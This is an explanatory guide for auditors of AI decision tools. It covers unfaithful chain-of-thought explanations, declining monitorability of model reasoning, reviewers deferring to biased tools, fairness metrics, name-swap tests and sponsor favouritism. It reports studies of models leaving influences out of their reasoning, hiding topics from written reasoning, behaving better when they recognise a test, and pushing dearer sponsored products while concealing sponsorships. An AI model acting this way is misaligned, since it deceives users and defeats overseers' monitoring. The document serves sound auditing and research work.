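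In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) went on to study two mechanisms that could produce this. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate. An adviser may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

A language model has no guilt to relieve, and in the book experiment the models used nearly the same tactics with and without the label. But people write the system prompt and negotiate the commissions, and they may push harder once a notice is on the page. The auditor can look for this in the change log by comparing the prompt and ranking rules before and after the site introduced its disclosure.

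### Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If the borrower asks why the chatbot chose Birch, it will give her a reason, perhaps that Birch decides quickly. The model generates this reason as it generates any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reason matches what caused the recommendation. A stated reason that did not produce the output is an unfaithful explanation. It can still be true, because Birch may well decide quickly even if the chatbot would have recommended it just as often had it been slower.

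Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence than a reason given afterwards, because the answer can depend on the text that precedes it. The written reasoning can still omit a factor that influenced the answer.

An auditor can test for such omissions by planting a cue. For the loan chatbot, the auditor collects 1,000 borrowers' questions and records the recommendations. The auditor then runs the same questions again, with one line added to the material the chatbot reads, stating that Birch is the site's preferred partner. For each recommendation that switched to Birch, the auditor checks whether the explanation mentions the partnership.

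Suppose 200 recommendations switch to Birch and 50 of the explanations mention the partnership. Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The auditor estimates how many by running the original questions again without the cue. If 30 switch to Birch, the cue caused about 170 of the 200 switches, and the explanations for at least 120 of those didn't mention the partnership.

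In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to how a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. For *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions for models that write out their reasoning. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so an auditor should repeat the test on the current tool rather than rely on those rates.

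Researchers who favour reading a model's reasoning accept these limits. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended the method as one safeguard among several. They warned that it misses some misbehaviour and could stop working as developers change how they build models.

The evidence since then supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. In December 2026, its report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives two of the results. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition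 student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

Choosing between two loans takes far less thought than solving a competition problem, so a model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning could weigh Birch's commission and leave no trace in the log. This also limits how much reassurance a newer check can provide, in which the operator has a second model read the first one's actions and reasoning for signs of trouble. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes such monitoring as typical practice for AI agents.

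Models will probably keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reaches this conclusion after examining how much models can work out without writing, and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better tend to work out more without writing, and training by trial and reward can increase this control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies.

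The log is still worth reading because it can contain evidence of bias, although the absence of such evidence does not clear the tool. If the chatbot's reasoning mentions favouring the site's partner, the auditor has a strong lead and can confirm it by removing the partnership from the prompt. If the reasoning never mentions the partnership, the auditor has to rely on testing whether the recommendations change when the cue does. The same caution applies to any explanation that a rejected applicant obtains through a legal right to explanation.

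The planted cue tests only for influences the auditor has thought of, and the list of interested parties is the best source of ideas. Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that an explanation is honest, since a model can write that it is setting the partnership aside and then recommend Birch anyway. The auditor should therefore count switched recommendations before reading the explanations.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased tool or follow it

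Human review is common in hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The University of Washington team tested whether reviewers would correct a tool that favoured one racial group.

The researchers recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and asked them to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth had a CV written for a different occupation. Since nobody was supposed to choose the fifth, every shortlist had to favour one group. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, and they based the moderate bias on how three real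 language models had ranked such CVs.

The results for the better-paid jobs are the clearest.

| Simulated recommendation | How often it favoured White candidates | How often reviewers did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate tilt towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate tilt against them | 26% | 25% |
| White candidates only | 100% | 90% |
| No White candidates | 0% | 9% |

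Without the tool, people treated the groups equally. With a moderately biased tool, they reproduced its bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. Reversing a moderate bias moved the tool's recommendations by 47 points and the reviewers' choices by 50, so the reviewers removed none of it. They resisted only extreme bias, removing about a fifth of the difference. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said in a statement quoted by HR Dive, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases."

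A low opinion of the tool did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who rated the recommendations as poor, a tool that favoured only non-White candidates still cut the share of mainly White shortlists for the better-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Without a test, an operator's assurance that its reviewers are experienced and sceptical is therefore weak evidence that they will resist a biased tool.

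The experiment made it easy to follow the tool. The four real candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the recommendation as a tie-breaker lost nothing and acted reasonably in that one case. Each person also saw only three rounds with recommendations, too few to notice a moderate bias. Real recruiters have more at stake and may know the job better, and they will sometimes override the tool because one candidate is clearly better. But many applicants near a cut-off are close to equal, and even a small bias in the recommendations decides those cases.

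Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier experiments produced conflicting results on whether people reduce or amplify a tool's bias. The closest predecessor to their study, by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, was about a third of the size and used a tool that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Other work they cite found that people are less likely to over-rely on a tool when the task is easy, and that explanations help them most when it is hard. A result from CV screening may not hold for medical claims, so an auditor should test the reviewers who actually do the job.

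### Making the review more than a formality

Auditors usually start by measuring how often reviewers overrule the tool, but a rate of 2% could mean either that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. An auditor can find out which by planting errors. Suppose the auditor takes 200 past cases where independent experts agree on the right decision, reverses the tool's recommendation in half of them, and adds them all to the reviewers' normal queue. If reviewers overrule 90 of the 100 reversed recommendations, they are doing their job, but if they overrule only five, their approval adds almost nothing. The auditor has to intercept these decisions before they reach a real applicant or patient.

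Obvious errors test only whether reviewers are paying attention. In the hiring experiment, participants chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), and the researchers excluded those rounds before measuring bias. Participants still reproduced the tool's bias in the remaining rounds, when they had been paying attention. The planted cases should therefore include close calls, with the recommendation favouring one group in some copies of a case and another group in the rest, so that the auditor can measure how much the recommendation influences reviewers.

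Bias training has weaker support. Some participants took a test of unconscious associations before screening CVs, and their preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in the better-paid jobs was about 13% higher, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test seemed to change whom participants favoured, but Wilson and colleagues report no sign that it made participants follow the tool less.

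Participants who saw no recommendation were even-handed, so it looks more promising for employers to have reviewers record their own choice before they see the tool's, and give a reason if they then change it. The experiment did not test this arrangement, and some reviewers would still switch to the tool's choice. But the record would show how often they switched and in whose favour, which an ordinary approval does not show.

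Reviewers also need the original documents, enough time to read them, and permission to disagree. Participants in the hiring experiment had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match real screening. If an insurer's reviewer has to clear 60 claims an hour, an auditor can expect the reviewer to defer to the tool, even without running an experiment. It also matters whether overruling the tool takes extra paperwork or counts against the reviewer's targets. The same questions apply to the clinicians who must review every denial in WISeR.

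Even a careful reviewer sees only one case at a time, so the operator should compare how often reviewers approve and overrule the tool across groups of people, and across sponsored and unsponsored products.

All of this takes time, and organisations buy these tools to save time. Wilson and colleagues mention one company that reported cutting its hiring time by 90%. An employer could keep much of that saving by having reviewers judge a random one in twenty applications without seeing the tool's recommendation. Within a few thousand applications, this would show whether the reviewers' independent decisions match the tool's recommendations, though it would not correct every unfair decision.

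## Testing whether the tool treats groups of people unfairly

An auditor first chooses a decision to examine and the groups to compare. The auditor then collects real outcomes or builds artificial cases, chooses a measure of fairness, and calculates it with its margin of error. The last steps are to repeat the calculation for each job, branch or product and look for the cause of any gap. The order matters because someone who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that suits the client.

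The auditor should compare groups on the decision that changes what happens to people. If a CV-screening tool scores applicants out of 100 and recruiters open only the CVs that score above 60, the auditor should compare how often each group scores above 60. Two groups could have the same average score even if one group's scores cluster just below the cut-off. Auditors usually take the groups from discrimination law, which covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. Combinations, such as Black women, are also worth checking if they include enough people to measure.

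Real outcomes show what the tool did to actual applicants, but the records often have gaps. Many employers do not know their applicants' race. A lender cannot observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it could estimate this by approving a small random sample of applicants from below the cut-off. An insurer could ask independent clinicians to judge the requests it denied. Artificial cases avoid these gaps because the auditor chooses each applicant's characteristics, though a tool may treat invented applicants differently from real ones.

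### Choosing a measure

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 50 of 100 White applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.7. Under the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the difference is also statistically significant. An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing who was qualified, but the ratio therefore cannot show whether a gap was justified.

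It also works badly for tools that approve almost everyone. If an insurer approves 98% of one group's claims and 96% of another's, the impact ratio is 0.98, close to parity, even though the second group's claims are denied twice as often.

Error rates compare a tool's results with the truth about each person. The false positive rate is the share of people the tool flags among those who don't have the trait it is meant to detect. The false negative rate is the share it misses among those who do. Suppose an insurer uses a tool to detect improper claims. If it flags 100 of 1,000 proper claims, its false positive rate is 10%, and if it misses 60 of 200 improper ones, its false negative rate is 30%. The auditor has to check what "positive" means in each tool, because that affects which error hurts the person being assessed. A false positive hurts the patient in this example, but in a tool that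 looks for good job candidates, a false negative hurts the applicant.

A tool is calibrated if its scores mean the same thing for every group. Among borrowers given a 30% chance of default, about 30% should default in each group. A cruder version of this test compares each group's positive predictive value, which is the share of people above the cut-off whom the tool was right to flag.

### The dispute over COMPAS

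A tool can pass one of these measures and fail another, as a dispute over COMPAS showed. COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of the county's scores through a public-records request and checked whether police had rearrested each person within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted medium and high scores as "higher risk" and reported the results by race. The base rates below (the share of each group that police rearrested) are calculated from its counts.

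| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labelled low risk. Both kinds of error favoured White defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the score was biased.

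Northpointe (later renamed equivant), the company behind COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued from the position of a judge, who sees a score but does not yet know what the defendant will do. A higher-risk label was right about 60% of the time for both races, so the judge had no reason to read it differently for a Black defendant. ProPublica accepted that figure in its reply but pointed again to the unequal error rates.

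Both sides' figures were correct, and no adjustment to the score could have satisfied them both. In a group of 1,000 people, half of whom will reoffend, a tool with a false negative rate of 0.3 and a positive predictive value of 0.6 flags 70% of the 500 reoffenders, or 350 people. Those 350 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it flags about 583 people in total. The other 233 are among the 500 people who will not reoffend, which makes the false positive rate 47%.

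Suppose that in another group of 1,000 people, 30% will reoffend and the other two figures are the same. The tool flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 350 people altogether, so it also flags 140 of the 700 people who will not reoffend, or 20%. The tool is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense, yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with the higher reoffending rate.

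The same steps work for any base rate *p*. The tool correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who will not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

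If two groups have different base rates and the same positive predictive value, they can share a false positive rate or a false negative rate, but not both, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, if the tool had had the same predictive value and false negative rate for White defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

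A county could equalise the error rates by setting a different cut-off for each race. The label would then be right more often for one race than for the other, and the county could treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which may be unlawful.

The base rates may also be inaccurate. They are based on arrests, not crimes, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded gap between the groups overstates the real one. ProPublica also made a data-processing error. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that correcting it lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the predictive values, but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates. The conflict between the measures remains as long as the two groups' base rates differ at all.

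When a tool can keep someone in jail or deny them treatment, auditors have a strong case for giving the false positive rate the most weight, because false positives harm people who did nothing to cause the mistake. An auditor who does this should still publish the other figures and the base rates, so that readers who disagree can judge for themselves.

### How many people the test needs

Even a large gap can be chance if the groups are small. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no real difference, and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a difference that does exist. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, that requires roughly:

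people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An audit needs about 385 people in each group to tell a selection rate of 50% from one of 40%. Telling 50% from 48% takes about 9,800 per group, because a gap one-fifth the size needs about 25 times as many people. Audits of more selective jobs also need larger samples. Selection rates of 10% and 8% have the same impact ratio as 50% and 40%, but telling them apart takes about 3,200 people per group.

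With fewer people, the auditor should report a range. If a tool passes 25 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29 points in favour of men to 9 points in favour of women. An audit report can accurately call this "no significant difference", but a reader could easily take that to mean the tool is fair.

### How pooled results hide bias

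The quickest way to enlarge the sample is to combine several jobs, but this can hide unfair treatment. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from group X and 30 of 100 from group Y for job A, and the numbers are reversed for job B. Across both jobs, each group has 80 of 200 applications selected, so the pooled impact ratio is 1.0. For each job separately, the ratio is 0.6 and the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

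Pooling results across jobs can also create a gap. Suppose a tool selects 60% of applicants from each group for one job and 20% for another. If 80 of 100 people in group X apply for the first job and 20 for the second, while group Y does the reverse, the tool selects 52 people from X and only 28 from Y. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although each job has the same selection rate for both groups.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, found this problem in data on about 4.2 million job applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applications, from December 2018 to December 2022, went through one vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the relevant role from random people in its database, though several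 positions can share one model. Applicants who score below 0.5 get a "do not recommend", and recruiters are unlikely to consider them further.

The pooled results pass the four-fifths rule. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar finding, and the company tries to remove bias from every model it builds.

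But US guidance applies the rule to each job, and Bommasani and colleagues did the same. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data, and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883. These counts are corrected for testing hundreds of positions at once, which should keep false alarms to about one in twenty flagged positions. Without the correction, the count for Black applicants would be 136. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in those positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

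Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the team's summary for general readers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black people's applications that went to such positions, and 31% of Black applicants applied to at least one.

The summary explains how the average can look fair by describing a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, called this "roughly the pattern we found". The paper's figures suggest a slightly different explanation, in which many positions with small gaps or none diluted the severe gaps in the average. The paper found adverse impact against White applicants in only 4 of 877 positions, so the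 severe gaps ran almost entirely in one direction. An auditor who looks only for jobs with opposite biases could therefore miss the problem.

The true number of affected positions is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants had not reported their race and the team left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported it. Even with 30 people from one group, an auditor can reliably detect only gaps of about 25 percentage points or more if the tool recommends half of a very large comparison group.

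Adverse impact is a reason to investigate, but does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how good the applicants were, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. Games also differ from CVs, so the percentages may not apply to other vendors, but the lesson about averages does. Audits that follow the official guidance on New York City's audit law still appear to merge data from several employers.

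The study also found a harm that comparing groups would miss. One in ten people who applied to four positions were rejected from all four, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every position below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Looking for the cause of a gap

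If a gap remains after these checks, the auditor should find the stage where it appears. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment instead of testing one piece of software. If few women apply because few saw the advertisement, changing the screening model will not help much.

If the gap does come from the model, a good first thing to check is what the model is trained to predict. The pymetrics models learn to find people who resemble current staff. This could reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce, but the study did not test whether it explains the gap.

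*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) is the classic study of a badly chosen target. It examined a commercial tool that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The tool did not use race. It predicted what each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients got less care than equally sick White patients, so they cost less and received lower scores. At the score where the tool automatically selected patients, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

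Checking calibration against cost would have missed this, because the tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with illness instead. An auditor can make the same kind of comparison whenever a tool's target stands in for something else, as arrests stand in for crimes in the COMPAS data.

The developer later worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule barring discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. The rule also required hospitals and insurers to look for tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input. That search would have found the 2019 tool, which used age and sex, but a list of its inputs would not have revealed the cause of the racial gap, which was a badly chosen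 prediction target.

The problem has since reappeared in another form with language models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite work in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. A hospital that used such predictions to allocate care could repeat the earlier mistake, even if it never chose an outcome for the model to be trained to predict.

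### What swap tests on language models have found

An auditor can also run a swap test on a language model, changing only the applicant's name or stated group to see whether that causes a different decision. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of fictitious profiles for real US job advertisements. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White one. Each model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

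Only pairs with different answers carry information about bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, choosing only the White name in 953 and only the Black name in 443, a net gap of 2.1% of all pairs. If names made no difference, the split should be about even. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data, subtracts one from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides by the number of differing pairs. This gives (510 − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, well above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

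None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven significantly favoured Black names, even after correcting for testing 14 models, by at most 3 percentage points. Most of the later models also favoured women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also found that five of seven models preferred female candidates without mentioning this preference in their written reasoning. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones. An auditor should therefore test for bias in both directions and not assume that a model with no racial gap is fair to everyone.

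In medicine, the results depend on which groups and decisions the researchers test. Young and Matthews gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain and varied only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons across the models showed a difference that survived statistical correction, although US doctors have long undertreated minority patients' pain and a model trained on human writing might be expected to do the same. The pain ratings were close enough to rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioid decisions were less certain, and the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

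The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One configuration gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose in 6% of its responses, while another did so in 93%. A hospital that changes models could alter every patient's treatment without creating any gap between groups.

An earlier experiment did find large gaps. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different patient descriptions. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, and advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. Young and Matthews did not vary sexual orientation or income, so their result does not conflict with these findings. Omar and colleagues also found that models recommended more urgent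 or invasive care for Black patients. That is harder to reconcile with the newer result, though the two studies tested different models and decisions.

### How artificial cases invent or miss bias

Critics object that swap tests measure how a model handles artificial questions, and one such test did indicate bias where there was none. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) had nine open models compare pairs of CVs that differed only in a section on community activities and interests. When the models had to pick a winner, the results implied an impact ratio of 0.39 against minority candidates. The models were mostly picking whichever CV came first, and they also preferred CVs with that section filled in. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models tied at least 94% of the pairs, and the apparent bias disappeared.

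Allowing ties does not fully solve the problem, because a real recruiter cannot interview everyone. A better test uses candidates of differing quality and gives each group the strong and weak CVs equally often. Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no demographic effect that remained after correction when they swapped names, built their rankings this way. They still nearly reported a false result from the part of the test where they reworded the instructions, because Black and White names were on different applications there. A gap of 0.32 points shrank to 0.01 once they compared the same applications.

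Random variation can look like bias too. Young and Matthews cite a clinical AI agent that changed its decision in 8.7% of repeated runs with nothing altered. If changing a patient's race flips 9% of that agent's decisions, that is little evidence of bias, because the rate is barely higher than it was with no change. The auditor should rerun the unchanged cases, as in the planted-cue test, and use several names per group so that one unusual name does not decide the result.

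A simple test can also miss bias that appears in real use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple tests in which instructions against bias seemed to work. They then added ordinary details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and a demand for only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates, despite the same instructions. An auditor should therefore test with the employer's actual system prompt and job advertisements.

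Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models the purpose of the requests they were given. The models identified a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when shown identical CVs under different names, but 2% of the time when given the disguised rankings. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models they were being evaluated greatly reduced their bias in a task about donations. Nobody has shown that recognising a test hides racial bias in hiring, but disguising the test takes little effort.

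A name is also only one sign of a person's background, and it can suggest social class as well as race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and to do the reverse with others. In their mortgage experiment, Agarwal and colleagues used no names and found a gap of 20 points by changing a neighbourhood description. Removing names from CVs is weak protection too, because the models in Chen and Xiao's study could often infer an applicant's background from the activities listed.

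Averages can also hide effects here. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had models summarise CVs for a later hiring decision. The facts stayed largely the same under different names, but the praise and criticism varied, mostly in the extreme cases. The auditor should count how many individual decisions change, as well as measuring the average gap, and compare that count with how many change when the same input is rerun.

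An auditor can check whether a test is sensitive enough by planting a known bias in the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in their medical rankings, the analysis estimated it at 0.48. It could not reliably distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero, so finding no bias with that test does not rule out a small one.

Even the best swap test could not have found the bias that Bommasani and colleagues found, because the pymetrics models analyse how people play games, and a game record contains no name to change. That kind of bias appears only in real applicants' results. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which ran swap tests on CV-screening models, recommends auditing with real applicant data and repeating the evaluation after every model update.

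## Testing whether the tool favours a sponsor, its maker or its own opinions

An auditor tests for favouritism with a swap test that changes only who gains from the advice. For the loan chatbot, the auditor could write 100 borrowers' questions and run each one three times: with no sponsor in the system prompt, with Birch as sponsor, and with Alder as sponsor.

Suppose the chatbot recommends Birch for 30 of the 100 questions when it has no sponsor, 55 when Birch is the sponsor, and 20 when Alder is. Birch therefore gets about 25 more recommendations by being the sponsor. An auditor who tested only the version sponsored by Birch would see 55 and could not tell how many Birch would have received without sponsoring the chatbot.

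If the test uses real lenders, the auditor should rotate the sponsorship among several of them, because a model may already favour a famous name. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the options, as in tests for group bias. It helps to start with two loans on identical terms, because even a mild preference for the sponsor will show. The auditor can then raise the price of the sponsor's loan in steps to find out how much more expensive it can get before the tool stops recommending it.

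A hundred trials give only a rough estimate. If a tool picks the sponsor's product in 83 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%. The estimated effect of sponsorship is even less precise. If the tool picked the same product in 60 of 100 trials without a sponsor, the effect is 23 percentage points, with an interval from about 11 to 35. Four times as many trials would halve the width of that interval. The trials should also use different questions, since a hundred runs of one question show only how the tool handles that question.

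### Selling the dearer flight

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models from seven families in this way. They began by listing seven ways a chatbot can serve a company at the user's expense. It can:

- recommend the dearer of two equal products
- interrupt a purchase to offer a sponsor's alternative
- describe the sponsor's product in flattering or false terms
- hide the sponsorship
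- hide a drawback, such as the price
- send the user to a paid service for something it could do itself
- recommend a service that is likely to harm the user

The list draws on US advertising law and on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

In most of the tests, the model was used as an assistant on a flight-booking website. Its system prompt included a request to prioritise three sponsoring airlines, which the researchers chose at random for each trial. A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model received two options with similar schedules. The unsponsored flight cost between $500 and $699, and the sponsored one between $1,200 and $1,500. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

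Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows five of the newer models. A range means the rate varied with the customer's apparent wealth and the reasoning setting.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Mentioned it to a customer booking another airline | Hid the sponsorship when mentioning it | Suggested a payday lender |
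|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 61–76% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 81–99% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 56–90% | 95–100% | 0–1% |

The system prompt asked the models to favour the sponsors but did not order them to, so it is fair to object that they were only doing what the operator asked, as a human sales agent would. The experiment therefore measures how far each model goes along with a mild commercial request. The customer pays about $750 extra whatever the reason, but knowing the reason helps an auditor assign responsibility. The operator wrote the request, and its choice of model determined how often customers paid extra.

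Wu and colleagues report no trials without a sponsor. This probably matters little when one of two similar flights costs about twice as much, since little besides sponsorship would lead a model to choose the more expensive one. It would matter more for loans, where a borrower might reasonably pay extra for a faster loan.

If an operator cites a system prompt that tells the model to put customers first, an auditor should test the instruction's effect and give no credit for its presence alone. Such an instruction worked on many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the sponsored flight more often when told to act only in the customer's interest, in many cases more than 90% of the time.

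### Richer and poorer customers

On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of richer customers and 49% of poorer ones. Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps, recommending it to 65% of richer customers and 8% of poorer ones when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning tended to widen the gap, mainly because the models then recommended the expensive sponsored flight to richer customers more often.

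The richer and poorer customers also had different reasons for travelling. The richer ones, such as neurosurgeons and senior lawyers, were flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat. The poorer ones, who worked in places like warehouses and fast-food restaurants, were flying because of a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. A model might try harder to save money for someone in trouble, whatever they earn. An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of wealth should give both groups the same reasons for travelling.

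A separate part of the study did vary money directly, by giving the model the customer's funds and the website's commission. Wu and colleagues fitted the results to this formula:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β × (cheap fare − dear fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × dear fare)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The term after β is the customer's loss from buying the more expensive ticket, as a share of their wealth, and the term after γ is the website's commission. A high value of either coefficient means that the model responds strongly to that term. The researchers rescaled both terms, so each coefficient shows the effect of a typical change (one standard deviation) in its term. The intercept, α, gives the model's tendency to recommend the sponsor when both terms are average.

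The formula needs α in log-odds, where 0 means a 50% chance, but the published values are almost certainly probabilities. An appendix table for a simpler version of the formula labels its intercepts as probabilities. The other tables don't state a scale, but the model's fit indicates it. Claude 4.5 Opus has an intercept of 0.00 and a log-likelihood of 0.00, which means perfect prediction. If an intercept of 0.00 meant even odds, the log-likelihood would be about −0.69, the value for a coin toss. So Claude, with reasoning on, essentially never recommended the sponsored flight in this part of the study.

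GPT-5.1 with reasoning recommends the sponsored flight 33% of the time in an average case (intercept = 0.33). This falls to about 18% if the customer's loss is one standard deviation larger (β = 0.81) and rises to about 41% if the commission is one standard deviation larger (γ = 0.35). Most models responded to the customer's loss, but they responded less consistently to the commission.

Even when customers could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time on average.

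### Interruptions, hidden sponsors and payday loans

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored one anyway. The researchers found no false statements about prices, stops or flight times, but some models praised the sponsored flight more than the one the customer asked for. Grok 4.1 Fast did this in 93–97% of the cases where it mentioned the sponsor, and Claude 4.5 Opus in 0–4%.

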